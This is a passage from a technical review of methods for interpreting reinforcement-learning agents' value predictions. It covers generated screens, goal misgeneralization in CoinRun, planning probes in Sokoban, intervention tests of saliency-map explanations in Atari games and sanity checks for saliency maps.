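Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had the same problem with Atari agents and solved it by restricting the search. They trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 frames of an agent's play, then used its decoder to turn a short code into a screen. Gradient descent changes the code instead of the pixels, so the result should stay close to a plausible screen.

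An ordinary autoencoder tends to blur away small objects such as the ball in Pong. Their training loss for a screen s and its reconstruction ŝ therefore has three parts:

L = L_p + ηL_a + λL_KL

L_p is the pixel error, weighted towards the areas that guided backpropagation highlights. L_a = ‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖² compares the agent's outputs (Q values, for a DQN) on the two screens. L_KL keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so the search can start from a random code. η and λ are fixed weights.

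To test the generator, the researchers let the agent play while seeing only reconstructed screens. In Pong it scored 14, the same as with the real screens, compared with −8 using an ordinary autoencoder. In Q\*bert it scored 31, compared with 64 on the real screens, so those reconstructions still lacked much of what the agent needed.

The search for a high or low value uses a smooth version of the maximum:

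M(q) = Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

For Q values of 1 and 3, M is 2.76 when β = 1 and almost exactly 3 when β = 5. Minimising M(q) finds screens where even the best action has a low predicted value. To find good situations, the method maximises −M(−q), which approximates the smallest Q value. This is stricter than looking for a high V, because a screen where one action has a Q value of 10 and another has a Q value of 0 has a V of 10 but would score close to 0 in this search.

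The method revealed a weakness in a Seaquest agent. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for screens that gave a high Q value to one particular action, many of the results showed very little oxygen. This makes sense for moving up, but it happened for every other action too. They then watched the agent play and found that it died mainly from running out of oxygen.

Rupprecht and colleagues also trained an actor-critic to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. The screens with the lowest predicted values showed cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never a car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned that pedestrians matter. In a second simulator with distracted pedestrians, the agent did run people over.

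The generated screens alone would have been weak evidence for this. The pedestrians in the first simulator were careful, so the generator was probably trained on few near-collisions and may have been unable to generate one. The method can produce new screens, and 73% of the samples differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. But when a situation never appears in the samples, the cause could be either the generator or the critic.

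### Moving the coin

The coin in CoinRun always appears beside a wall, so the example patches for a "coin" feature can't show whether the feature would activate without the wall.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on 100,000 levels of a slightly different version of the game and then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, so the trained agent probably collected most of these coins in passing.

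Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The critic seems to have learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin. Saturation could explain why the coin made no difference to the value at the end of a level, with the wall alone bringing the value close to its maximum. But the coin also made no difference earlier, where the value had room to rise.

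Their gradient maps were less informative. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the signs of the gradients were often hard to understand. The researchers acknowledge that the maps alone could not rule out some influence from the coin.

The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value peaked just to the left of the wall, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached it. This behaviour is consistent with a rule like "go right". A perfect explanation of the critic would therefore have led to a wrong prediction of what the agent does.

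These results don't contradict the earlier study, where a coin-like shape raised the value. That agent had a different network and trained for ten times as many steps. Its coin feature may also work only beside a wall, since the misread shape was next to one. Repeating the comparison with and without coins on that agent would help settle this.

A little variation largely fixes the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also cope with coins elsewhere. This fits the diversity hypothesis, because 100,000 different layouts are not diverse in the relevant way if the coin and the wall always appear together. A critic can learn more precise rules if the game requires them. *Visualizing the World Model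 in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) found that in the survival game Crafter, a diamond usually raised the value only when the agent had the pickaxe needed to mine it.

### Editing goals and plans

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* and found that 11 of the 128 filters in one layer were active where the cheese was. Setting a single activation in one of them to +5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

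They also replaced the activations of the 11 filters with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The filters therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information. Moving the cheese itself still steered the agent better than editing all 11 filters, so, as with the buzzsaws, the network had other ways of detecting the cheese.

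In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for information about an agent's future moves inside its network. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. The network's memory holds 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read specific information from these numbers. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto a square and from which direction, and another predicted whether it would push a box off the square and in which direction. Both did far better than similar probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information.

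A probe might still find information that the network never uses. To test this, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weight vector to the memory g of a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

Here wₖ is the vector for one answer, such as "left" or "never". Each test level had a short and a long route. The intervention added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. It succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

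| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, used as a control, were about as large as the probe vectors and sometimes worked surprisingly well, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The evidence for the probe vectors is clearest on the box's route in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

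Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network represents moves about 50 steps in advance. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the plan can be read without probes. Individual filters, which they call path channels, are active on the squares where a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. Editing the box filters redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the filters that track the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to filters that merely correlated with the plan.

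Each step in Sokoban reduces the total reward by 0.1, so a longer remaining path should mean a lower value. The researchers in the same study think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels. They did not test this, but it would be simple to activate extra squares and see whether the predicted value falls.

### Looking for value inside a network

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used a linear model to predict the value output of the chess program AlphaZero from concepts that human players use. Early in training, the number and type of pieces predicted the value well. King safety, threats and mobility became useful predictors at about 32,000 training steps. The linear model shows how the value relates to these concepts, but it can't show that the network calculates the value from them.

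Other studies train probes to find value in networks that have no critic. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) did this for models that control robots from images and written instructions. Its probes still worked with the task and time step held constant, so they were not just measuring how long the robot had been working. But random projections already gave an R² of 0.39 (1 is a perfect prediction), and DINOv2 and CLIP, two general image models, gave about as strong a signal as the robot models. Neither was trained to control a robot, so their signal probably reflects visible progress on the task rather than an estimate of future reward.

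A network can also represent value without using it to choose actions. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) trained probes to predict which of two actions, such as clicking on different items in a simulated online shop, would lead to a better outcome for a language-model agent. It found that the agents represented the actions' values, but these values did not determine what the agents did.

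## Testing a saliency explanation by changing the game

Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the critic valued the end of the level, which the gradient maps alone could not establish. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen argue that researchers should test explanations drawn from saliency maps by changing the game and checking whether the explanation still holds. They surveyed how other researchers had used saliency maps, proposed a way to test the resulting explanations, and tried it on three examples.

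### From pixels to objects and aims

A saliency map shows how the network's output changes when some pixels change, but the explanations people draw from it are usually about objects and aims, such as "the agent aims at tunnels". Pixels and outputs are several steps removed from objects and aims. The game draws a picture from its internal state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks. The network computes action scores and a value prediction from that picture, and the behaviour people see is a long series of actions.

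Blurring a patch changes the picture without changing the game state. No state of Breakout produces a half-blurred ball, so the network's response to one may have little to do with normal play. Viewers also have to infer what the network has learned from the highlights and its behaviour, and more than one explanation may fit.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What changes | Example |
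|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Pixels only | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Pixels and game state, but not the concept of interest | Mirroring the wall in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | Pixels, game state and the concept of interest | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

Most saliency methods distort the input. Semantics-preserving interventions are better for testing an explanation because they lead to a clear prediction: if a highlight reflects the concept "tunnel", it should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. Whether an intervention preserves the semantics depends on the concept. For example, mirroring the wall preserves "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the left".

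To make explanations testable, they recommend a template:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

In the tunnel example, the bricks are salient, the agent has supposedly learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and the behaviour, B, is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The template works for a critic if B is instead a change in the value prediction. The claim would then be that the critic predicts more reward whenever a tunnel is nearly finished, which anyone with the network could check.

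### 46 claims and three tests

For the survey, Atrey and colleagues started with 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also offered an explanation of what it had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three of the 46 (7%) had further evidence.

Two of the three tests came from the same paper. Its maps suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised its route, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent did not eat it. They also flipped a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, where the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third test, Rupprecht and colleagues checked their Seaquest agent's problem with oxygen. The untested claims included the "tunneling mode" in Breakout and the claim that DQNs base their estimates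 on the score pixels.

Some claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. A testable version might be that replacing the diver with an enemy would leave the Q value of shooting unchanged.

The claims are not independent, because 17 of the 46 come from a single paper that tested none of them. Leaving that paper out raises the share of claims with further evidence only to 10%, so the main finding doesn't depend on it. Few of the claims concern value predictions, as only about eight of the 46 mention a critic, a value or a Q value.

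### A wrong map or a wrong reading

When an explanation based on a saliency map fails, either the map misrepresents how the network's output depends on the screen, or the map is correct and the viewer has read too much into it.

Suppose a critic predicts 2.5 if there is a gap at the left end of the wall and 2 otherwise. Blurring the gap lowers the value by 0.5, so the gap gets a saliency score of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. If the gap moves to the right, the value is 2 with or without the blur, and the score is 0. Both maps are correct, but a viewer who saw only the first would be wrong to conclude that a tunnel anywhere in the wall raises the prediction, because only a gap on the left does. If a method also highlighted the gap on the right, perhaps because of its sharp edges, the map itself would be wrong.

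A wrong map calls for a better saliency method, but a wrong reading of the map has to be fixed by narrowing the claim or gathering more evidence. The experiments by Atrey and colleagues mostly show wrong readings, although they are often cited as evidence against saliency maps.

### Moving the Breakout bricks

All three experiments used A2C agents trained for 40 million steps. The games ran in Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets users set the position of every object. For each altered state, the researchers made gradient, blur and object saliency maps.

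The first experiment tested whether a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. In the original frame, the saliency map highlighted the tunnel brightly. The researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, which moved the tunnel but kept its shape. The highlight grew weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the highlights still didn't mirror the original pattern. They concluded that the brightness depended on where the tunnel was, and that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

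This is evidence that the original map was misinterpreted. The map may still have correctly shown that the tunnel affected the output in that position. The experiment relies on the maps being correct, because it uses the change in brightness in the new maps as evidence about how the network responds to tunnels.

The results are also limited to pictures of individual frames, with no measure of how much the highlights vary between frames. The researchers didn't check whether the agent aimed the ball at the moved tunnel or whether the critic's prediction changed. A highlight could fade while the prediction stayed the same, for example if something else on the screen was enough to keep it high.

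An obvious objection is that the agent had never encountered these tunnels. The Breakout agents in earlier studies by Greydanus and colleagues and by Zahavy and colleagues both dug on the left. An agent that always digs in one place would not learn about tunnels elsewhere, so its response to a moved tunnel may not show how it handles the usual one.

Replying that a moved tunnel is unfamiliar to the agent defends only the narrow claim that the agent aims at the tunnel it usually digs. If the claim is that the agent aims at tunnels anywhere, failing on an unfamiliar one counts against it. To test the narrow claim, one could take screens with the usual tunnel, put the missing bricks back and compare the critic's predictions for the two versions. Both would be fairly familiar, since the agent sees unbroken walls at the start of every game. The reply also undermines the original saliency map,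 because the map relies on blurred screens, which are just as unfamiliar to the agent as a moved tunnel.

### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to appear at the same point in each game. They changed the displayed score in four ways and ran each version 50 times for up to 1,000 steps.

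All four changes affected the total reward, mostly because the agent died earlier, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. The researchers then calculated, for each step, how far the reward and the saliency had moved from their original values, and correlated the two:

| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
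| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

Even the largest of these correlations, 0.274, accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. The gradient maps gave similar figures, between 0.26 and 0.29, for three of the changes. According to the paper's text, only one of the correlations for object maps is significant, but in its table all are significant except the one for the fixed score (p = 0.20). Either way, the p-values mean little, because they seem to have been calculated as if 1,000 consecutive steps were independent. When an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero and kept its reward constant for the remaining steps, which could also produce some correlation by itself.

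Again, the experiment didn't show that the maps were wrong. They highlighted the score, and changing the score affected how well the agent played, so the network was apparently using it. But equally bright highlights don't imply equally good play, because brightness shows how strongly the output depends on the digits, not which action the digits lead to. An agent that turns left at a score of 50 and right at 60 could be equally sensitive to the score both times, and showing it the wrong number would still make it turn the wrong way.

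The results even give some support to the idea that the agent used the score as a guide. However, the researchers measured the total reward, not the agent's route, so the results don't show whether the agent had memorised which turn to take at each score.

### Moving the Amidar enemies

Enemies close to the player seemed to be brighter on the maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first checked this impression by recording each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured their saliency again. If nearby enemies are brighter, the correlation between distance and saliency should be negative. These are the results for the object maps:

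| Enemy | Observed | Enemy moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because the paper gives it a p-value of 0.35, and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would be highly significant. If so, only enemy 4 was clearly brighter when it was close. When the researchers moved it, the correlation fell from −0.275 to −0.028, which suggests that distance was not the cause. For instance, enemy 4 may have come close mainly in parts of the maze where the agent was sensitive to enemies for some other reason.

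The second figure is imprecise, though. Its p-value of 0.75 implies only about 130 measurements, so the true correlation could be between roughly −0.2 and 0.15. The researchers also moved only enemies that were already salient, which could hide an effect of distance on whether an enemy becomes salient.

The blur maps support the original impression more than the paper suggests. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for them, but their table gives observed correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, each with a very small p-value. When they moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to within about 0.13 of zero, and only enemy 1's was still significant (p = 0.01). For the gradient maps, every figure under intervention is exactly 0, including the p-values, which looks more like a calculation error than a finding.

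The viewers mostly misread the object maps, in which four of the five enemies were not clearly brighter when they were close. Enemy 4 in those maps and the enemies in the blur maps were brighter when close, but distance probably did not cause most of the difference. In both cases, the viewers' reading of the maps was wrong. The maps themselves might be wrong if the agent reliably avoided nearby enemies while the maps showed no response to them, but the experiment did not measure avoidance.

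### How far the results apply to value predictions

None of the three experiments isolates the critic. The Breakout pictures show the actor's and the critic's saliency in separate colours, but the conclusion about aiming concerns the agent's actions. For Amidar, the paper reports one saliency figure for each object or display, without separating the actor from the critic. It compares these figures with the reward the agent collected, which is closer to the actual return than to the critic's prediction of it.

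The general argument applies to value predictions too. A saliency map of the critic also shows how its output responds to changed pixels, and "the critic values tunnels" is as much a guess about objects as "the agent aims at tunnels". The specific results may not apply, because the critic might respond to a tunnel anywhere even if the actor doesn't, or the other way round. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) found that the performance of saliency methods differs considerably between state values and action values, so a method that works for one may not work for the other.

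Claims about a critic are easier to test than claims about behaviour, because you can change the state, run the network once and compare the new prediction with the original, without playing out the game.

### Reading the critic directly

Naderi and colleagues did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Their experiments show how to test a claim about what a critic has learned, although they did not test a saliency map. Their PPO agent receives not pixels but a list of what is on each square and in its inventory, so they could remove one object without the side effects of a blur.

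They took states from just before the agent first collected a diamond in an episode and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. If the critic knows the rule, the version with both should have the highest value. They tested other rules in similar ways:

| Expected result | States or pairs tested | Critic agreed | Random order |
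|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe has the highest value | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe has the highest value | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Ripe plant has a higher value than unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Late-game inventory lowers the value, early and late in the game | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |

The last row reflects the game's reward system. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, so a full inventory is a sign that few rewards remain. Tools therefore tend to lower the predicted value, but an iron pickaxe raises it when there is a diamond to mine. A saliency map of one screen could highlight the pickaxe in either case, so it would not show that the pickaxe's effect depends on the diamond.

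The critic's predictions also depended on the agent's needs. In 82% of 9,473 states, seeing water raised the predicted value more when the agent was low on both water and health than in the other combinations tested. The figure for cows, a source of food, was 83%.

These tests have problems too. The researchers replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can also mine, so the replacement was not neutral. All the diamond states came from moments when the agent was about to succeed, so the results may not hold for distant diamonds. A failed test can also be misleading. The critic usually gives stone a lower value when the agent has a wood pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to mine it. The critic may still have learned this rule, because stone is so common that the effect of having an extra tool outweighs the effect of being able to mine it.

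Atari games are harder to edit because their source code isn't public. Maier, Bayer and Krauss offer a possible way round this in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They rebuilt the console as a program that reproduces the memory and screen exactly in all 64 games they tested and supplies approximate gradients from pixels back to the console's memory. In principle, researchers could combine these with a critic's gradients to estimate how the value depends on the game state stored in memory, such as the ball's position. They did not try this with an agent.

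### Checking whether the agent fails

Most other tests change the game and measure the agent's score. The brick experiment by Beylier and colleagues is one of the best because the maps predicted which algorithms would fail when the bricks changed colour. As a control, the researchers recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, and performance didn't drop for any of the four algorithms. In this case, the results supported both the maps and the interpretation of them.

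They took a similar precaution with their two-ball version of Pong. Swapping the balls' colours did not change which one the agents preferred, so the preference wasn't simply for a bright pixel value.

Another of their experiments is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and the maps suggested that it relied mainly on sensing its own joints and muscles, not on seeing the buttons. Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with buttons that moved, and these agents' maps gave the buttons significantly more relevance (p = 0.009). This shows that the maps respond to what a task requires, but not that the original agents ignored the buttons. Testing that would require moving the buttons for those agents and seeing where they pressed.

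Researchers have also tried to answer the objection about unfamiliar situations by making games easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) tested agents on simplified Atari games, such as a version of Freeway in which all the cars have stopped. More than 120 people tried 15 of the games, and their scores rose in 13, but the agents' scores usually dropped. Even IMPALA, the best of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

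This rules out the explanation that the new games were harder. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because a game can be easier for people and still look different from the images the network was trained on. A large drop shows that what the agent learned is fragile, but not which object it relied on. A test needs a control like the one Beylier and colleagues used to identify that object.

Blüml and colleagues argue that changing the environment is the only way to expose an agent's shortcuts. That claim is too strong, since deleting the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun network also revealed what the agent relied on. But their main example, Pong, shows why a saliency map may not be enough.

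### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the Pong shortcut in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* by training agents that choose actions with a readable decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and their heights have a correlation of 99.6%.

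The researchers then tested ordinary deep agents. The saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem like sensible things for a player to watch. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents did no better than random ones.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested a milder change in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. A PPO agent's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, compared with −20.1 for random play. An agent trained on the changed game scored 18.1, so the task was learnable. Human players scored about the same in both versions (−13.7 and −12.2). The original agent still did better than random play on the changed game, so it may have made some use of the ball.

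Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt that such maps are faithful. But the maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, which turned out to matter a great deal. Viewers wrongly assumed that the agent watched the opponent to hit the ball past it, when it was using the opponent to locate the ball. A highlight shows that an object matters, but not what the network uses it for. The maps may also have exaggerated the ball's importance, but testing that would require moving the ball while keeping the opponent still.

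These experiments test how the agent chooses actions, and the same highlight could mean something different on a saliency map of the critic. The agent is more likely to score when its opponent is out of position, so the critic should respond to the opponent's paddle even if the actor relies entirely on the ball.

One of the untested claims in the 2020 survey is that the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues was overfitted to its opponent. That claim is now more plausible, because the later agents failed when the opponent changed. But they apparently failed because they relied on the opponent's paddle, not because they had learned a precise series of moves, so a correct prediction about behaviour doesn't confirm the explanation behind it.

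The amount of highlighting can also be a poor guide to what an agent will do. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) showed a Minecraft-playing agent a real tree and a villager made to look like part of a tree. The gradient maps gave slightly more weight to the real tree, but in at least one run the agent attacked the villager.

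## Whether a saliency map reflects the trained network

Moving an object in a game mostly tests the conclusions people draw from a saliency map. But the map itself can be wrong, if it highlights things that have little to do with what the network computes. Researchers can check for this by keeping the screen fixed and changing the network. If a network with random weights produces the same map as a trained one, the map can't be showing anything the trained network learned.

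### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests to check whether saliency maps for image classifiers reflect the trained network. For the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map with the original after each step. For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network can't have learned what distinguishes the digit 3 from an 8, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

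The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. These were the main results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Gradient times input | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed |

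In the weight test, the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. In the label test they did change, but they still highlighted most of the digit, so a person could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

The mixed results came from multiplying by the input. Suppose an image has two black background pixels and two digit pixels, x = (0, 0, 1, 1). The trained network's gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.5, −0.3) and the random network's is (−0.1, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2). Gradient times input is then (0, 0, 0.5, −0.3) for the trained network and (0, 0, −0.4, 0.2) for the random one. The signs are reversed, but both maps show a digit on an empty background. The same could easily happen with Atari games, where much of the screen is often black.

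Adebayo and colleagues also showed that some maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. They explained this with a one-layer network that applies a 3 by 3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. Inside an evenly coloured area, these are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

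### Objections to the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the result depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map highlights the digit both for a trained network and for a random network that responds to any bright line. The two maps can therefore match even if the saliency method works perfectly.

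Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which they knew what the map should highlight. In one, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the random network's. The evidence consists of example images, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that the method ignores the weights. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones, since both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass it on these tasks.

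Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with how the test measures similarity. One common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), includes this factor for each pair of matching patches A and B:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If C is small and the variances are equal, the factor is roughly the correlation between the patches. Two maps of pure noise have a correlation of about zero, which is almost the best possible score in this test. Gradients in ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so gradient maps may have passed partly because they are noisy.

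Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising only the upper layers should leave a correct map partly unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past some layers, randomising a layer left many of the outputs clearly correlated with the originals. When they instead tested maps by covering the highlighted parts of images, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

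The argument about lower layers can't explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when all the layers were random, but the choice of task might. Rosynski and colleagues reject the criticism of guided backpropagation for game-playing agents. They found that the contrast between positive and negative gradients became stronger the better an agent was trained, which wouldn't happen if the method only traced edges. Passing the test is still only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and highlight the wrong pixels.

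### The weight test on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André applied the weight test to game-playing agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained DQNs on Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods that alter the screen: SARFA, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, occlusion sensitivity, RISE and LIME. Occlusion sensitivity covers one square patch at a time with a single colour. RISE covers many random parts of the screen at once and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the screen into segments, removes different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results.

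They used 1,000 states from each game and randomised the networks layer by layer, starting with the output. Most of the maps changed about as much as those of the best methods in earlier tests on image classifiers, but the blur maps changed relatively little when they randomised the output layer. This is a serious problem for explaining a value, because the output layer determines how each hidden unit affects that value.

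The researchers found that using black circles instead of blurred ones made hardly any difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q value, instead of the squared changes in all the Q values, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

Some algebra suggests why. If blurring a patch moves the latent state by Δh, and the matrix W holds the output layer's weights, the original score is:

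S = ½‖WΔh‖²

If W is random and there are many actions, S is roughly proportional to ‖Δh‖², so it mainly measures how far the latent state moved. The change in one action's Q value is w·Δh, which also depends on the direction of the movement. A critic has only one output, so its blur maps should have less of this problem, but the study didn't include any actor-critics.

LIME also scored poorly on one of the three similarity measures, probably for a harmless reason. It gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so all its maps of a given screen have the same hard edges, whatever the network's weights are.

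### Uncovering the screen a few pixels at a time

Huber, Limmer and André used an insertion measure to test whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's output. They covered the whole screen, uncovered the 84 highest-ranked pixels in the map, and ran the network. They then repeated this with the next 84 pixels until the whole screen was visible. If the map is good, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered.

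They covered the screens either with black or with random pixel values. In one version they measured the chosen action's Q value, divided by its Q value on the complete screen. They tested LIME with three ways of dividing up the screen, and the table of average areas shows the one called SLIC:

| Game and cover | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
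| Ms. Pacman, random | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Breakout, black | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, random | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | −0.53 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite, black | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, random | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders, black | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, random | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.39 | −0.88 | −1.10 |

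Occlusion beat the random maps in every game when the cover was black, the colour of occlusion's own patches. When the cover was random, it did worse than the random maps in Ms. Pacman and Frostbite. Switching occlusion's patches to grey reversed the pattern. Its score with random cover rose to 2.98 in Ms. Pacman and 3.54 in Frostbite, and its scores with black cover dropped to about the level of a random map. So a map gets a higher score partly for being made in the same way as the test.

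The best method also depended on the output. A second version measured the advantage of the chosen action. With black cover, SARFA had the highest score in every game except Breakout. In Ms. Pacman it scored 1.70, compared with 0.06 for random maps. This makes sense because SARFA was designed to explain the choice of action. None of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at highlighted the game score, whereas the other methods' maps regularly did. With random cover, all the methods did poorly, and random maps scored highest in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

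The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings for the methods and chose ones that did well on the insertion measure itself, so the maps probably score better than they would with untuned settings.

### Screens unlike anything in training

Some of the areas in the table are too large to indicate a good map. The Q values are divided by the Q value of the complete screen, so an ideal map should bring the ratio close to 1 almost immediately and keep it there. If the horizontal axis has a length of 1, the area should then be about 1, but occlusion scored 5.65 in Frostbite. On average, the partly black screens must have had much higher predictions than the real screens they came from, and these inflated predictions improved occlusion's score.

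With random cover, every average value prediction in Breakout and Space Invaders was negative. The score in these games never goes down, so a negative prediction can't be right for any screen.

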